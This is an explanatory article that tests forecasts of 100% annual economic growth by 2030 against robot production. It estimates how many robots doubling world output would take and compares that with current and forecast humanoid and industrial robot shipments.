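# Can robot production scale fast enough to support 100% annual economic growth by 2030?

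## What does 100% annual growth mean, and who expects it?

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces. It is usually measured by real gross domestic product (real GDP), the market value of all the goods and services a country produces for final use in a given period, adjusted for price changes. Gross world product is the total for all countries. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that studied whether AI could change this trend.

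In December 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that triple-digit growth, meaning at least 100% a year, was possible in about five years. At 100% annual growth, real output doubles in twelve months. Several researchers estimate that an economy could double about once a year after full automation, when machines can do all the physical and cognitive work that people do in production. Those estimates assume that the economy is already automated. Whether an automated economy could exist and be running at full speed by 2030 depends largely on how fast the world can build robots.

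### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that produces 100 units one year and 103 the next has grown by 3%. Each year's percentage applies to a larger base, so an economy growing 3% a year doubles sooner than it would by adding 3 units every year. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If annual growth is *g*, the continuous growth rate is ln(1 + *g*), the rate at which output rises at each instant when growth is even through the year. The two rates are almost the same at ordinary growth speeds but differ significantly at high ones. Annual growth of 100% is a continuous rate of 0.693 per year, while a continuous rate of 1.0 would make the economy 2.72 times as large after a year.

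| Annual growth | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time of the economy | Size after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.030 | 23.4 years | 1.16 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 3.7 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 32 |

Open Philanthropy used "explosive growth" to mean growth above 30% a year, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the same threshold in the current debate. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with one year at 100% growth.

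The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. For the third quarter of 2025, BEA (2026) reported 4.4%, which means the economy grew 1.1% in those three months. To double in a year at a steady pace, an economy has to grow by about 19% a quarter, or 1.3% a week. It would therefore grow more in one week than the United States did in that whole quarter.

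Real GDP can double without the economy producing twice as much of everything. On a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell says that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate its growth by averaging the growth of very different goods, with weights that depend on prices, and new goods keep entering the average.

### Musk's prediction

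In a post on 24 December 2025, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced, Musk wrote, "Double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months." He added that "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years", on the condition that "applied intelligence is proxy for economic growth, which it should be". He therefore predicted growth above 10% outright, but called growth above 100% only possible, around the end of 2030, if the economy keeps pace with applied intelligence, a term he did not define.

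On 23 December, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) had put growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. Sri (2025) noted in *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months* that this was the fastest pace in two years. Musk did not mention the release, but press coverage immediately connected it to his forecast.

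US growth has not reached double digits so far. It fell to an annual rate of 0.5% in the last quarter of 2025, according to BEA, though a chart published with *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives a later figure of 0.2%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows growth recovering to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, the same as the latest figure available when Musk wrote. His window runs from late December 2026 to late June 2027, so the prediction can still come true, but growth would have to more than double within about three quarters.

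It is less clear what would count as success for the triple-digit half, because Musk named no country. ForkLog took him to mean the United States, and Sri inserted "[for U.S.]" into the quotation. Whether he meant the United States or the world matters because the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market prices. If it doubled its output in a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world output would rise by a little under 30%. A single country can also import robots, which the world as a whole cannot do.

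How long the growth lasts also matters. A single quarter's annualised rate is a weak test. US growth passed 30% at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic shutdowns, but output fell over the year as a whole. Doubling output in a full calendar year is much harder. Doubling it year after year is harder still, because the factories, mines and power stations behind it must keep doubling too. Five such years would make the economy 32 times as large.

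Musk's next big economic forecast shows the difference between a growth rate and a one-off rise in level. On 1 September 2026, he told a meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, by video link that AI would "probably increase the global economy by 20 to 30%", which he said meant 20 to 30 trillion dollars per year. Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026) describes the audience as finance ministers, while International Business Times' *Elon Musk Tells G20 Leaders AI Could Add $30 Trillion Yearly* places the speech at the G20 Innovation Ministerial.

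The dollar figure shows that the 20 to 30% is a total increase in output, not an annual growth rate. A world economy of about $100 trillion that becomes 20 to 30% larger produces an extra $20 to $30 trillion every year from then on, but the extra growth stops once the economy reaches that level. A growth rate of 30% a year would add $30 trillion in the first year and more in each year after, so output would pass $370 trillion within five years. The Romanian news site Gândul, in *Previziunile lui Elon Musk la reuniunea G20*, reported the increase as growth of 20 to 30% a year.

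Musk gave no date for reaching the new level. Spread over ten years, the rise would add 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points to annual growth; over five years, it would add 3.7 to 5.4. Either increase would be remarkable by recent standards but would leave annual growth far below 100%.

Musk's figure of 20 to 30% was mainly for what he called "digital AI". The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy* reports that he thought the gain could be ten times larger with humanoid robots, and that he expected more than a billion of them within ten years. A gain ten times larger would be 200 to 300%, making the economy three to four times its present size. If that took the same ten years, growth would average 12 to 15% a year, though Musk is not reported to have linked the gain to that period. Growth could still reach 100% in some years, because an economy that stayed flat for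 eight years and then doubled in each of the last two would also end up four times as large.

### Other forecasts on the same scale

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much slower growth than Musk's triple digits. Press accounts usually credit him with predicting 10 to 15% a year, but in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a range of 10 to 20%, which would double the economy every four to seven years. He worried that the gains would be uneven, with perhaps 50% growth in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, and little change elsewhere. He had earlier mentioned GDP growth of 5 to 10% with 10% unemployment at Davos, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*.

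His company's published scenarios are in a similar range. In the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI does nearly all knowledge work and growth reaches 15% a year. Anthropic says the economy would then double every 4.5 years, though at 15% compounded annually it would take almost five.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, comes closest to Musk. In a post that Musk endorsed, he advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a digest of an opinion piece that considers such forecasts extremely unlikely, treats this as growth of 100% a year, but Douglas gives no annual rate in the quoted passage. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of about 15% a year, and three about 23%; only ten would require 100%. Douglas was also writing about the 2030s, so even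 on the fastest reading his remark is not a forecast for 2030 itself. The same digest quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which allows for growth of 30% a year "and beyond".

Formal forecasts are well below 100% annual growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The highest is 30 percentage points, from a model by Epoch AI, but the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The second highest is 18%, from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Most of the others are below 2 percentage points. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and three other groups, the median respondent in every group expects US growth of 2.5% a year.

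### Why robots enter the question

Musk's argument depends mostly on his condition that applied intelligence is a proxy for growth. Amodei told Patel that computing power for AI was growing threefold a year. If computing power measured applied intelligence, and the economy grew at the same rate, the whole economy would triple annually. Amodei starts from the same growth in computing but expects the economy to grow 10 to 20% a year. The two men disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about how closely the rest of production can follow it.

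Much of production is physical. Software can be run on another computer within minutes and at little cost, but each additional excavator requires steel, motors, hydraulics and a factory with spare capacity. Houses, food, electricity, transport and many services, such as nursing and cleaning, also depend on manufactured equipment and manual labor. Even perfect AI software would need machines to do this work, and the computers that run the software must also be manufactured.

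Musk himself distinguishes between digital AI and robots. He told the G20 meeting that by the end of 2027 AI would probably do anything that does not require "shaping of atoms by hand". If humanoids would multiply the gain from digital AI by ten, about nine-tenths of the total gain would come from robots. Amodei expects AI to improve both the design and the control of robots, but he would "tack on another year or two" for robotics. He thinks robots would then spread through the economy quickly but not instantly.

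"Robot" covers several kinds of machine. An industrial robot is typically a programmable arm, fixed in place in a factory, that welds, paints or moves parts. Mobile robots carry goods around warehouses and hospitals, usually on wheels. Service robots do jobs such as cleaning floors or milking cows. A self-driving lorry is also a robot, but statistics generally count it as a vehicle.

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human body plan, meant to work in places and with tools made for people. Humanoids are attractive because an employer could in principle put them into existing jobs without rebuilding the workplace. But an automated economy would not need a humanoid for every task. A driverless combine harvester, for example, replaces many field hands without having a human shape. Machines also differ so much in the work they do that a count combining robot vacuum cleaners and welding arms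 is a poor measure of their total capacity for work.

A count of robots can also refer to either output, the number made in a year, or stock, the number in working order at a given date. Stock changes each year by that year's output minus the robots that wore out or were scrapped. Musk's billion humanoids is a stock. To reach it in ten years from almost nothing, factories would have to make an average of 100 million a year, plus replacements for any that broke. Alongside Musk's figure, Gândul reports shipments, which approximate output, of 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026.

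If robot production doubles every year for long enough, the number of working robots also doubles every year, and about half of them are less than a year old. The economy does not have to double when the number of robots does. Those 19,100 humanoids were about 275% more than the 5,100 in the first half of 2025, while the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

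## How many robots would it take to double output?

Doubling world output would take between 450 million and several billion robots. The low figure comes from dividing world output by the value of one robot's work, priced at an American wage. The higher figures come from estimating how much extra labour today's factories, farms and offices could use, since a robot without tools, materials or a place to work produces very little.

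### What a robot's work is worth

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considers a robot that works around the clock in place of human labour costing $30 an hour. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.) A year has 8,760 hours, so the robot does about $260,000 of work a year. Binder expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories build them in the same volumes as cars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. At a price of $30,000, Binder's robot would pay for itself in six weeks.

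The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The World Bank figure in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* is almost the same. At $260,000 of work per robot per year, matching that output would take about 450 million robots.

Doubling US output alone would take about 117 million robots. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the US share of world output at 14.6% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. That share is worth about $30.7 trillion. World output is larger by this measure, at $210.3 trillion, which would raise the number of robots needed worldwide to 800 million.

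The number of robots needed rises as the economy grows. In April, the IMF projected that world output in 2026 would be $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, which would take 480 million robots to double. That projection is still a fair guide, because the IMF's October forecast for growth in 2026 was unchanged from April at 3.1%, as The Korea Times reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

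Ten million robots would do $2.6 trillion of work a year, about 2% of world output. The IMF expects world output to grow by 2.6% in 2026 at market exchange rates, so ten million robots would add slightly less than one ordinary year of growth. Ten million is more than 500 times the 19,100 humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026.

Musk's billion humanoids would do $263 trillion of work and more than triple world output. His G20 remarks imply a gain of 200 to 300%, which is consistent with this estimate, though press accounts of the speech do not explain how he arrived at that range.

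All these figures are for a single doubling. For output to double every year, the number of robots added each year must also double, from 450 million in the first year to 7.2 billion in the fifth. The robots also need to be working from the start of the year. If factories deliver them evenly over twelve months, the average new robot works for only half of that year, so output rises by only half as much.

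### Why 450 million is too few

At $30,000 each, 450 million robots would cost $13.5 trillion, about 11% of world output in 2025. That would be a very low price for doubling the economy, and it depends on some generous assumptions. Binder does not make this calculation. He uses the $30 wage to calculate how soon a robot would repay its price, and he chooses not to convert physical output into GDP because he expects the prices of goods to collapse once machines make everything.

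The wage is too high for most of the world. In 2025, the United States had 4.3% of the world's population and 14.6% of its output at purchasing power parity, according to the IMF. Emerging and developing economies had 86.1% of the population but only 60.1% of output. A robot that replaces a farm worker in one of these countries adds much less value than one that replaces an American warehouse worker.

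Employment figures give a rough world average for hourly pay. The International Labour Organization estimates that about 3.6 billion people are in work, so output per worker is about $33,000 a year. If workers receive 60% of that, they earn about $20,000, or $10 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, a robot running all year does about $86,000 of work, and the number of robots needed to match world output rises from 450 million to 1.4 billion.

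Companies would send robots to high-wage countries first, but only a limited number could work there at $30 an hour. Running all year, 117 million robots would supply as much labour as 510 million full-time people, more than three times the roughly 160 million who now work in the United States. Wages would fall long before employers took on that many, and the value of each robot's work would fall with them.

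The $260,000 figure is also based on a robot that works as fast as a person and never stops for charging, repairs or waiting for parts. Today's humanoids are generally slower and do need to stop.

### How much extra labour a doubling needs

Another approach is to ask how output changes when the amount of labour changes. Economists often use a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of capital and labour. A common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

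Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) and *L* is labour. *A* covers technology and everything else, and stays constant in this example. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital owners and workers. With these exponents, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%.

If labour doubles and capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. Doubling output with labour alone takes 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as much labour. Each additional worker adds less than the one before because they all share the same machines. Once output has doubled, one more worker adds only 63% as much as the first extra worker did.

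A worker-equivalent is the work that a full-time person does in about 2,000 hours a year. If each of the world's 3.6 billion workers counts as one, multiplying labour by 3.2 brings the total to 11.4 billion, and robots would have to supply the additional 7.8 billion. A robot that runs all year at human speed supplies about 4.4 worker-equivalents, so doubling output would take 1.8 billion robots.

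Doubling output would take billions of robots because the world already has billions of workers, and the robots would have to do more than twice as much work as all of them together. Using a world average wage instead of an American one raises the estimate from 450 million robots to 1.4 billion, and accounting for the declining value of extra labour raises it to 1.8 billion.

For the United States alone, the production function implies that doubling output would take about 80 million robots, compared with 117 million if GDP is divided by the value of a robot's work. If American workers receive 60% of output, their labour is worth about $58 an hour on average, almost twice Binder's $30. Binder's figure is therefore low for American work as a whole, though much too high for work worldwide.

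These counts also assume that robots do every kind of work, including accountancy and teaching. If they add only physical labour, and physical labour receives half of all pay, its exponent is 0.3, and doubling output takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as much physical labour. If half the world's workers do physical jobs, robots would have to supply 16.3 billion worker-equivalents, which would take 3.7 billion robots. Physical jobs tend to pay less than office jobs, so they probably employ more than half of all workers. If they employ two-thirds, doubling output would take 5 billion robots.

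However, Binder argues that tasks machines cannot do would hold back growth less than one might expect, because workers freed from other tasks could do them. If robots took over all physical work, and the 1.8 billion people who had been doing it became equally productive in other jobs, non-physical labour would double. The number of robots needed would then fall from 3.7 billion to about 2.1 billion. This would require retraining half the world's workforce.

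### Slower robots and shorter hours

A robot that works half the hours in a year at half human speed does a quarter as much as one that runs around the clock at human speed, so every estimate of the number of robots needed becomes four times as large. Each robot does the work of about 1.1 full-time people, worth about $66,000 a year at $30 an hour.

| Calculation | Runs all year at human speed | Half the hours at half the speed |
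|---|---|---|
| Match US output at $30 an hour | 117 million | 470 million |
| Match world output at $30 an hour | 450 million | 1.8 billion |
| Double world output with extra labour of every kind | 1.8 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Double world output with extra physical labour only | 3.7 billion | 14.9 billion |

The last two rows keep the amount of other capital fixed, and the last row counts half of the world's workers as physical workers.

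The production function also gives lower estimates for smaller numbers of robots. Ten million robots running all year would raise world output by about 0.7%, compared with 2% when their work is priced at $30 an hour. If they ran for half the hours at half the speed, they would raise it by less than 0.2%. A billion robots would raise output by about 61% if they ran all year, and by 17% at half the hours and half the speed.

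At $30 an hour, a slower robot would still repay a $30,000 price in about 24 weeks, instead of six. Employers could therefore have good reason to buy every robot that factories can make, even while there are far too few to double the economy.

### Machines that do not look like people

These calculations use humanoids only as a convenient unit. Binder expects the workforce of an automated economy to consist of robot arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and mechanical arms on mobile bases of various sizes. Tools that these arms can hold directly would not need handles.

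Far fewer of these machines could do the same work. If the average machine did the work of ten full-time people, 780 million machines could supply 7.8 billion worker-equivalents, which would take 1.8 billion humanoids running all year. But an excavator contains much more steel than a humanoid and costs more to build, so fewer machines do not necessarily mean less manufacturing.

Fitting a self-driving system to an existing vehicle replaces the driver, so it can save a lot of labour with little new hardware. But a converted lorry carries no more per trip than before, so moving twice as much freight requires either more lorries or more hours on the road.

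### Robots need machinery, buildings and energy

Doubling output would take 7.8 billion extra worker-equivalents of labour without any new capital. If capital doubled too, it would take 3.6 billion, which 820 million robots could supply by running all year at human speed. The difference is greater for the next doubling, which would take another 1.6 billion robots with matching capital or 5.7 billion without any new capital.

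The Cobb–Douglas function probably overstates how easily labour can replace machinery. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is always one in a Cobb–Douglas function, but published estimates for capital and labour are often lower. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting shares of income, doubling output with capital fixed takes six times as much labour, or 4.1 billion robots running all year, and no number of robots could raise output above 2.5 times its present level. With an elasticity of 0.4, even an unlimited number of robots would raise output by only 84%.

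Some existing capital could use more labour. A factory with a single 40-hour shift is idle for 128 hours a week, and robots could run it at night and at weekends. Binder expects idle and underused factories to raise production early in a robot boom. But many power stations, refineries and steelworks already run day and night. A factory that runs four times as long also needs about four times as much material and much more electricity, so its suppliers soon need new equipment.

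At $30,000 each, 1.8 billion robots would cost $54 trillion, a little under half of world output in 2025. That many robots could double output only if they ran all year at human speed, did every kind of work, and replaced machinery as easily as the Cobb–Douglas function allows. If the robots did only physical work, at half the hours and half the speed, doubling output would cost about $450 trillion, almost four years of world output. Those robots would still share today's mines, power stations and factory floors, so doubling output cheaply also requires the rest of the capital stock to grow.

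## How many robots are made today?

Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most market researchers expect 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026. The lowest estimate of how many would be needed to double world output is 450 million. Other kinds of robot are much more common, but most do one narrow job, such as vacuuming a floor.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated the 2025 output of five types of robot and how quickly each had been growing since 2022.

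| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are robot vacuums. Quadrupeds have become cheap very quickly. Unitree (about 40% of the market) and its Chinese rivals have undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. The simplest models now cost about $1,600.

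### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the standard count of robotic arms. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. This total is about 5% above Epoch's separate estimate.

Robot installations have recently grown more slowly than Epoch's eight-year doubling time implies. They totaled 542,000 in 2024, 2% below their 2022 peak, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). From 2022 to 2025, they grew by less than 3% a year, and at that rate they would take about 25 years to double. Epoch's figure is closer to the longer record, since installations more than doubled in the decade to 2024. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029,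 which implies a doubling time of about ten years.

The working stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% from 2024 and more than double the 2018 figure. Factories installed 600,000 robots during the year, but the stock grew by roughly 400,000, so about a third of the new robots replaced old ones going out of use. All 5 million already contribute to today's output, so they do not count towards the robots needed to double it.

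China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500. 环球网's *中国已成为全球第二大工业机器人出口国* (2025) cites Chinese statistics that put the country's production at 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than IFR counted in the entire world that year. The Chinese figure probably includes machines outside IFR's definition, which requires a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement.

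An industrial robot costs about as much as the humanoid in the previous section's calculations. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing this by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the latest count available at the time, gives about $31,000 per robot.

### Conflicting counts of humanoids

At least six organisations have counted the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and the highest count is more than twice the lowest. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, published its own figures. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports the count of 19,100 by Smart Analytics Global, a smaller firm in California, which Gândul also reported. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026) reports a count of nearly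 25,000 by International Data Corporation (IDC), and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* (2026) reports one by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Two Chinese industry groups have claimed higher numbers for China alone, as reported in ChinaTechNews (2026) and Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Area covered |
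|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | World |
| Industry group headed by Zhang Feng | over 40,000 | Chinese makers |

The estimates vary partly because the firms define "humanoid" differently. According to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026), IDC includes machines in a "semi-human form", typically with a head, a torso and two arms. Many of these have wheels instead of legs. A stricter definition would exclude much of what the largest makers sell. For example, AgiBot, the market leader, has full-size, half-size and wheeled models (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend*, 2026).

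Companies also reach different totals depending on when they count a robot. According to its listing prospectus, which Liao cites, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The first and last figures differ by about 10%, so timing cannot explain a twofold difference between counts.

The three research firms probably disagree mostly about smaller companies. Their estimates for AgiBot are fairly close: 8,400 robots according to Smart Analytics Global, over 8,600 according to IDC and 9,700 according to Counterpoint. IDC's world total is about 3,000 higher than Counterpoint's, even though its AgiBot estimate is about 1,000 lower, so IDC must count about 4,000 more robots from other companies.

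AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 17,000 robots, according to Counterpoint. For the claim of 40,000 to be right, other Chinese makers must have shipped another 23,000, over four times as many as Counterpoint found for all other makers worldwide. Small, cheap models for homes and schools could account for some of these. But Zhang's group did not disclose how it counted, so its figure is weaker evidence than the lower ones.

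The counts for 2025 also vary, though less widely. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports about 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, while IDC counted about 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with Epoch's estimate.

### Is output still doubling every six months?

If output doubled every six months, it would quadruple in a year, from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 64,000 in 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. To reach 64,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 26,000 in the fourth quarter, over 60% more than in the third.

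A slightly lower total is more likely. If shipments rise by 41% in the last quarter, as a six-month doubling time requires, the year's total will be about 61,000. If they stay level, it will be about 54,000, which corresponds to a doubling time of a little under seven months. In August, Counterpoint projected more than 50,000 for the year, or growth of 210%, which implies a doubling time of 7.4 months.

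IDC's figures show faster growth over a full year. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 432% higher than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about five months. But growth slowed during that year. Shipments nearly tripled from about 4,700 in the first half of 2025 to roughly 13,300 in the second half, then slightly less than doubled to 25,000 in the first half of 2026.

Growth has still been much faster than some analysts expected at the start of the year. In January, the American bank Morgan Stanley forecast that China would ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026. It later raised the forecast to 28,000 and then 50,000, according to a news report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (I-Connect007, 2026) reports that TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, predicted a 94% rise in China's output. Counterpoint's world total for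 the first nine months of 2026 was more than double its total for all of 2025.

The world has only an estimated 57,000 or so humanoids, assuming all of them still work. This total adds Counterpoint's counts for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 to the roughly 3,000 that IDC's growth figures imply for 2024. The low estimate of how many it would take to double world output is nearly 8,000 times as large.

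### Makers and prices

Chinese companies make almost all of the world's humanoids, with a share of more than 97% in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. IDC's figure of 77.9% is the share of robots shipped to Chinese customers, though some reports describe it as dominance by Chinese makers. Smart Analytics Global estimates that over 85% went to Chinese customers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

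AgiBot had 43% of the market in the first half of the year and Unitree had 31%, according to Counterpoint. Three other Chinese companies, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju, followed with 5% or less each. The order can change quickly while shipments are this small. UBTECH shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half and roughly 3,200 in the third quarter, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. UBTECH accounted for more than half of the increase in world shipments from the first-half quarterly average to the third quarter, while AgiBot's shipments were roughly flat.

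Dividing IDC's revenue figure of $740 million by its count gives an average humanoid price of about $30,000 for the first half of 2026. Frost & Sullivan's figures give only $15,000. Including more small robots would lower the average price, but it should also raise total revenue, and Frost & Sullivan's total is lower than IDC's, at $540 million. The two firms must therefore disagree about prices or sales as well as about which robots to include.

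Prices also vary widely around the average. Unitree's child-sized model costs $13,500, while UBTECH reported revenue of about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, including related services, or about $110,000 per robot. The $30,000 price used earlier for a robot that can replace a worker is close to today's average but well below what UBTECH now charges for its full-size industrial models.

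### Tesla's targets

Tesla has by far the most ambitious production target of any humanoid maker. In October 2026, it began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in a former car-building area in Fremont, California. Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is just over a million a year, which is also Tesla's long-run goal for Fremont. Its goal for a later factory in Texas is 10 million a year.

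Manufacturers worldwide shipped about 1,200 humanoids a week in the third quarter of 2026, so Tesla alone would need to make 16 times as many. If it began with 100 a week, its weekly output would have to double about every eight weeks to reach the target on time. Musk told investors that output would grow slowly at first, and that engineers still needed to improve the robot's design so it could work for long periods without breaking down.

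Tesla's record with Optimus is poor. In March 2025, Musk told employees that he hoped to build about 5,000 that year and around 50,000 in 2026. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while IDC described the robot as still in internal testing. Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's estimate, the highest, gives Tesla almost 5% of the 2025 market, or nearly 800 robots, less than a sixth of the 5,000 Musk hoped for. Counterpoint counted installations, which could include robots working in Tesla's own factories.

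Tesla also cannot reach its 2026 target of 50,000 robots, which is about as many humanoids as Counterpoint expects the whole world to make this year. Tesla did not start its production line until October, and it was not among the five largest makers in Counterpoint's ranking for the first half of the year, when 650 robots were enough for fifth place.

Chinese companies have a better record, though their factory capacity is a poor guide to sales. By the end of 2025, UBTECH could build more than 6,000 humanoids a year, but it sold 1,079 that year. It has since raised its 2026 target for industrial Walker S models from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

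If Tesla reached both of its long-run goals, it would make 11 million humanoids a year. At that rate, building 450 million would take about 40 years, even if none wore out and had to be replaced.

### Market forecasts for 2030

Market researchers expect world output of humanoids in 2030 to be below Tesla's target for Fremont alone. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. By September, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, citing growing factory capacity, wider use and a new consumer market. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000. Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

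Banks often publish much larger figures for the distant future. RBC Capital Markets, for example, estimates a "total addressable market" of $9 trillion by 2050. This is how much customers might conceivably spend, so it cannot be compared with a forecast of shipments. Epoch AI has also released robotics questions with Metaculus, a forecasting website, which will allow predictions to be scored against outcomes.

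In all the forecasts for 2030, growth slows. Output would have to double roughly every 13 months to rise from about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030. Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies a doubling time of nearly 16 months.

If production grew steadily in line with IDC's forecast, manufacturers would make about 1.5 million humanoids between 2026 and 2030. If they all worked all year at human speed, they would raise world output by 0.1% to 0.3%, depending on whether we use the production function or value their work at $30 an hour. Market researchers' forecasts have been too low before, but even ten times as many robots would add no more than about 3%.

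### Extending the trend to 2031

Denain and Rivière also calculated that if the growth of 2022 to 2025 continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots by 2031. These figures appear to be running totals of all the robots made, rather than annual output. With a doubling time of three and a half years, for example, factories would make about 108 million wheeled robots in 2031, bringing the total made by then to about 600 million.

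Denain and Rivière consider the figure for humanoids much more speculative than the others. Doubling production takes only a few thousand more robots while the industry is small, as UBTECH's third quarter shows, but 10 million more once it makes 10 million a year. Most of today's humanoids also go to research and marketing, and those buyers will not need millions. But humanoid production has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and companies have so far invested little in automated production lines, so further investment could help sustain the growth.

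Small differences in the doubling time also make an enormous difference after a few years. The table starts from 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

| Doubling time of output | Output in 2030 | Total made by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (trend to 2025) | 16 million | 22 million |
| 7.4 months (Counterpoint's projection for 2026) | 4.4 million | 6.5 million |
| 10 months (quadrupeds) | 1 million | 1.8 million |
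| 12 months | 510,000 | 1 million |

Uncertainty about the current count matters much less. If the true figure for the first half of 2026 was 40,000 instead of 22,000, an industry doubling every six months would be only about five months further along.

Even the total in the fastest row is less than 5% of the 450 million robots in the lowest estimate. If robot production kept doubling every six months, the total would pass 450 million in early 2033. About a year later, it would pass 1.8 billion, the number needed to double world output with extra labour of every kind.

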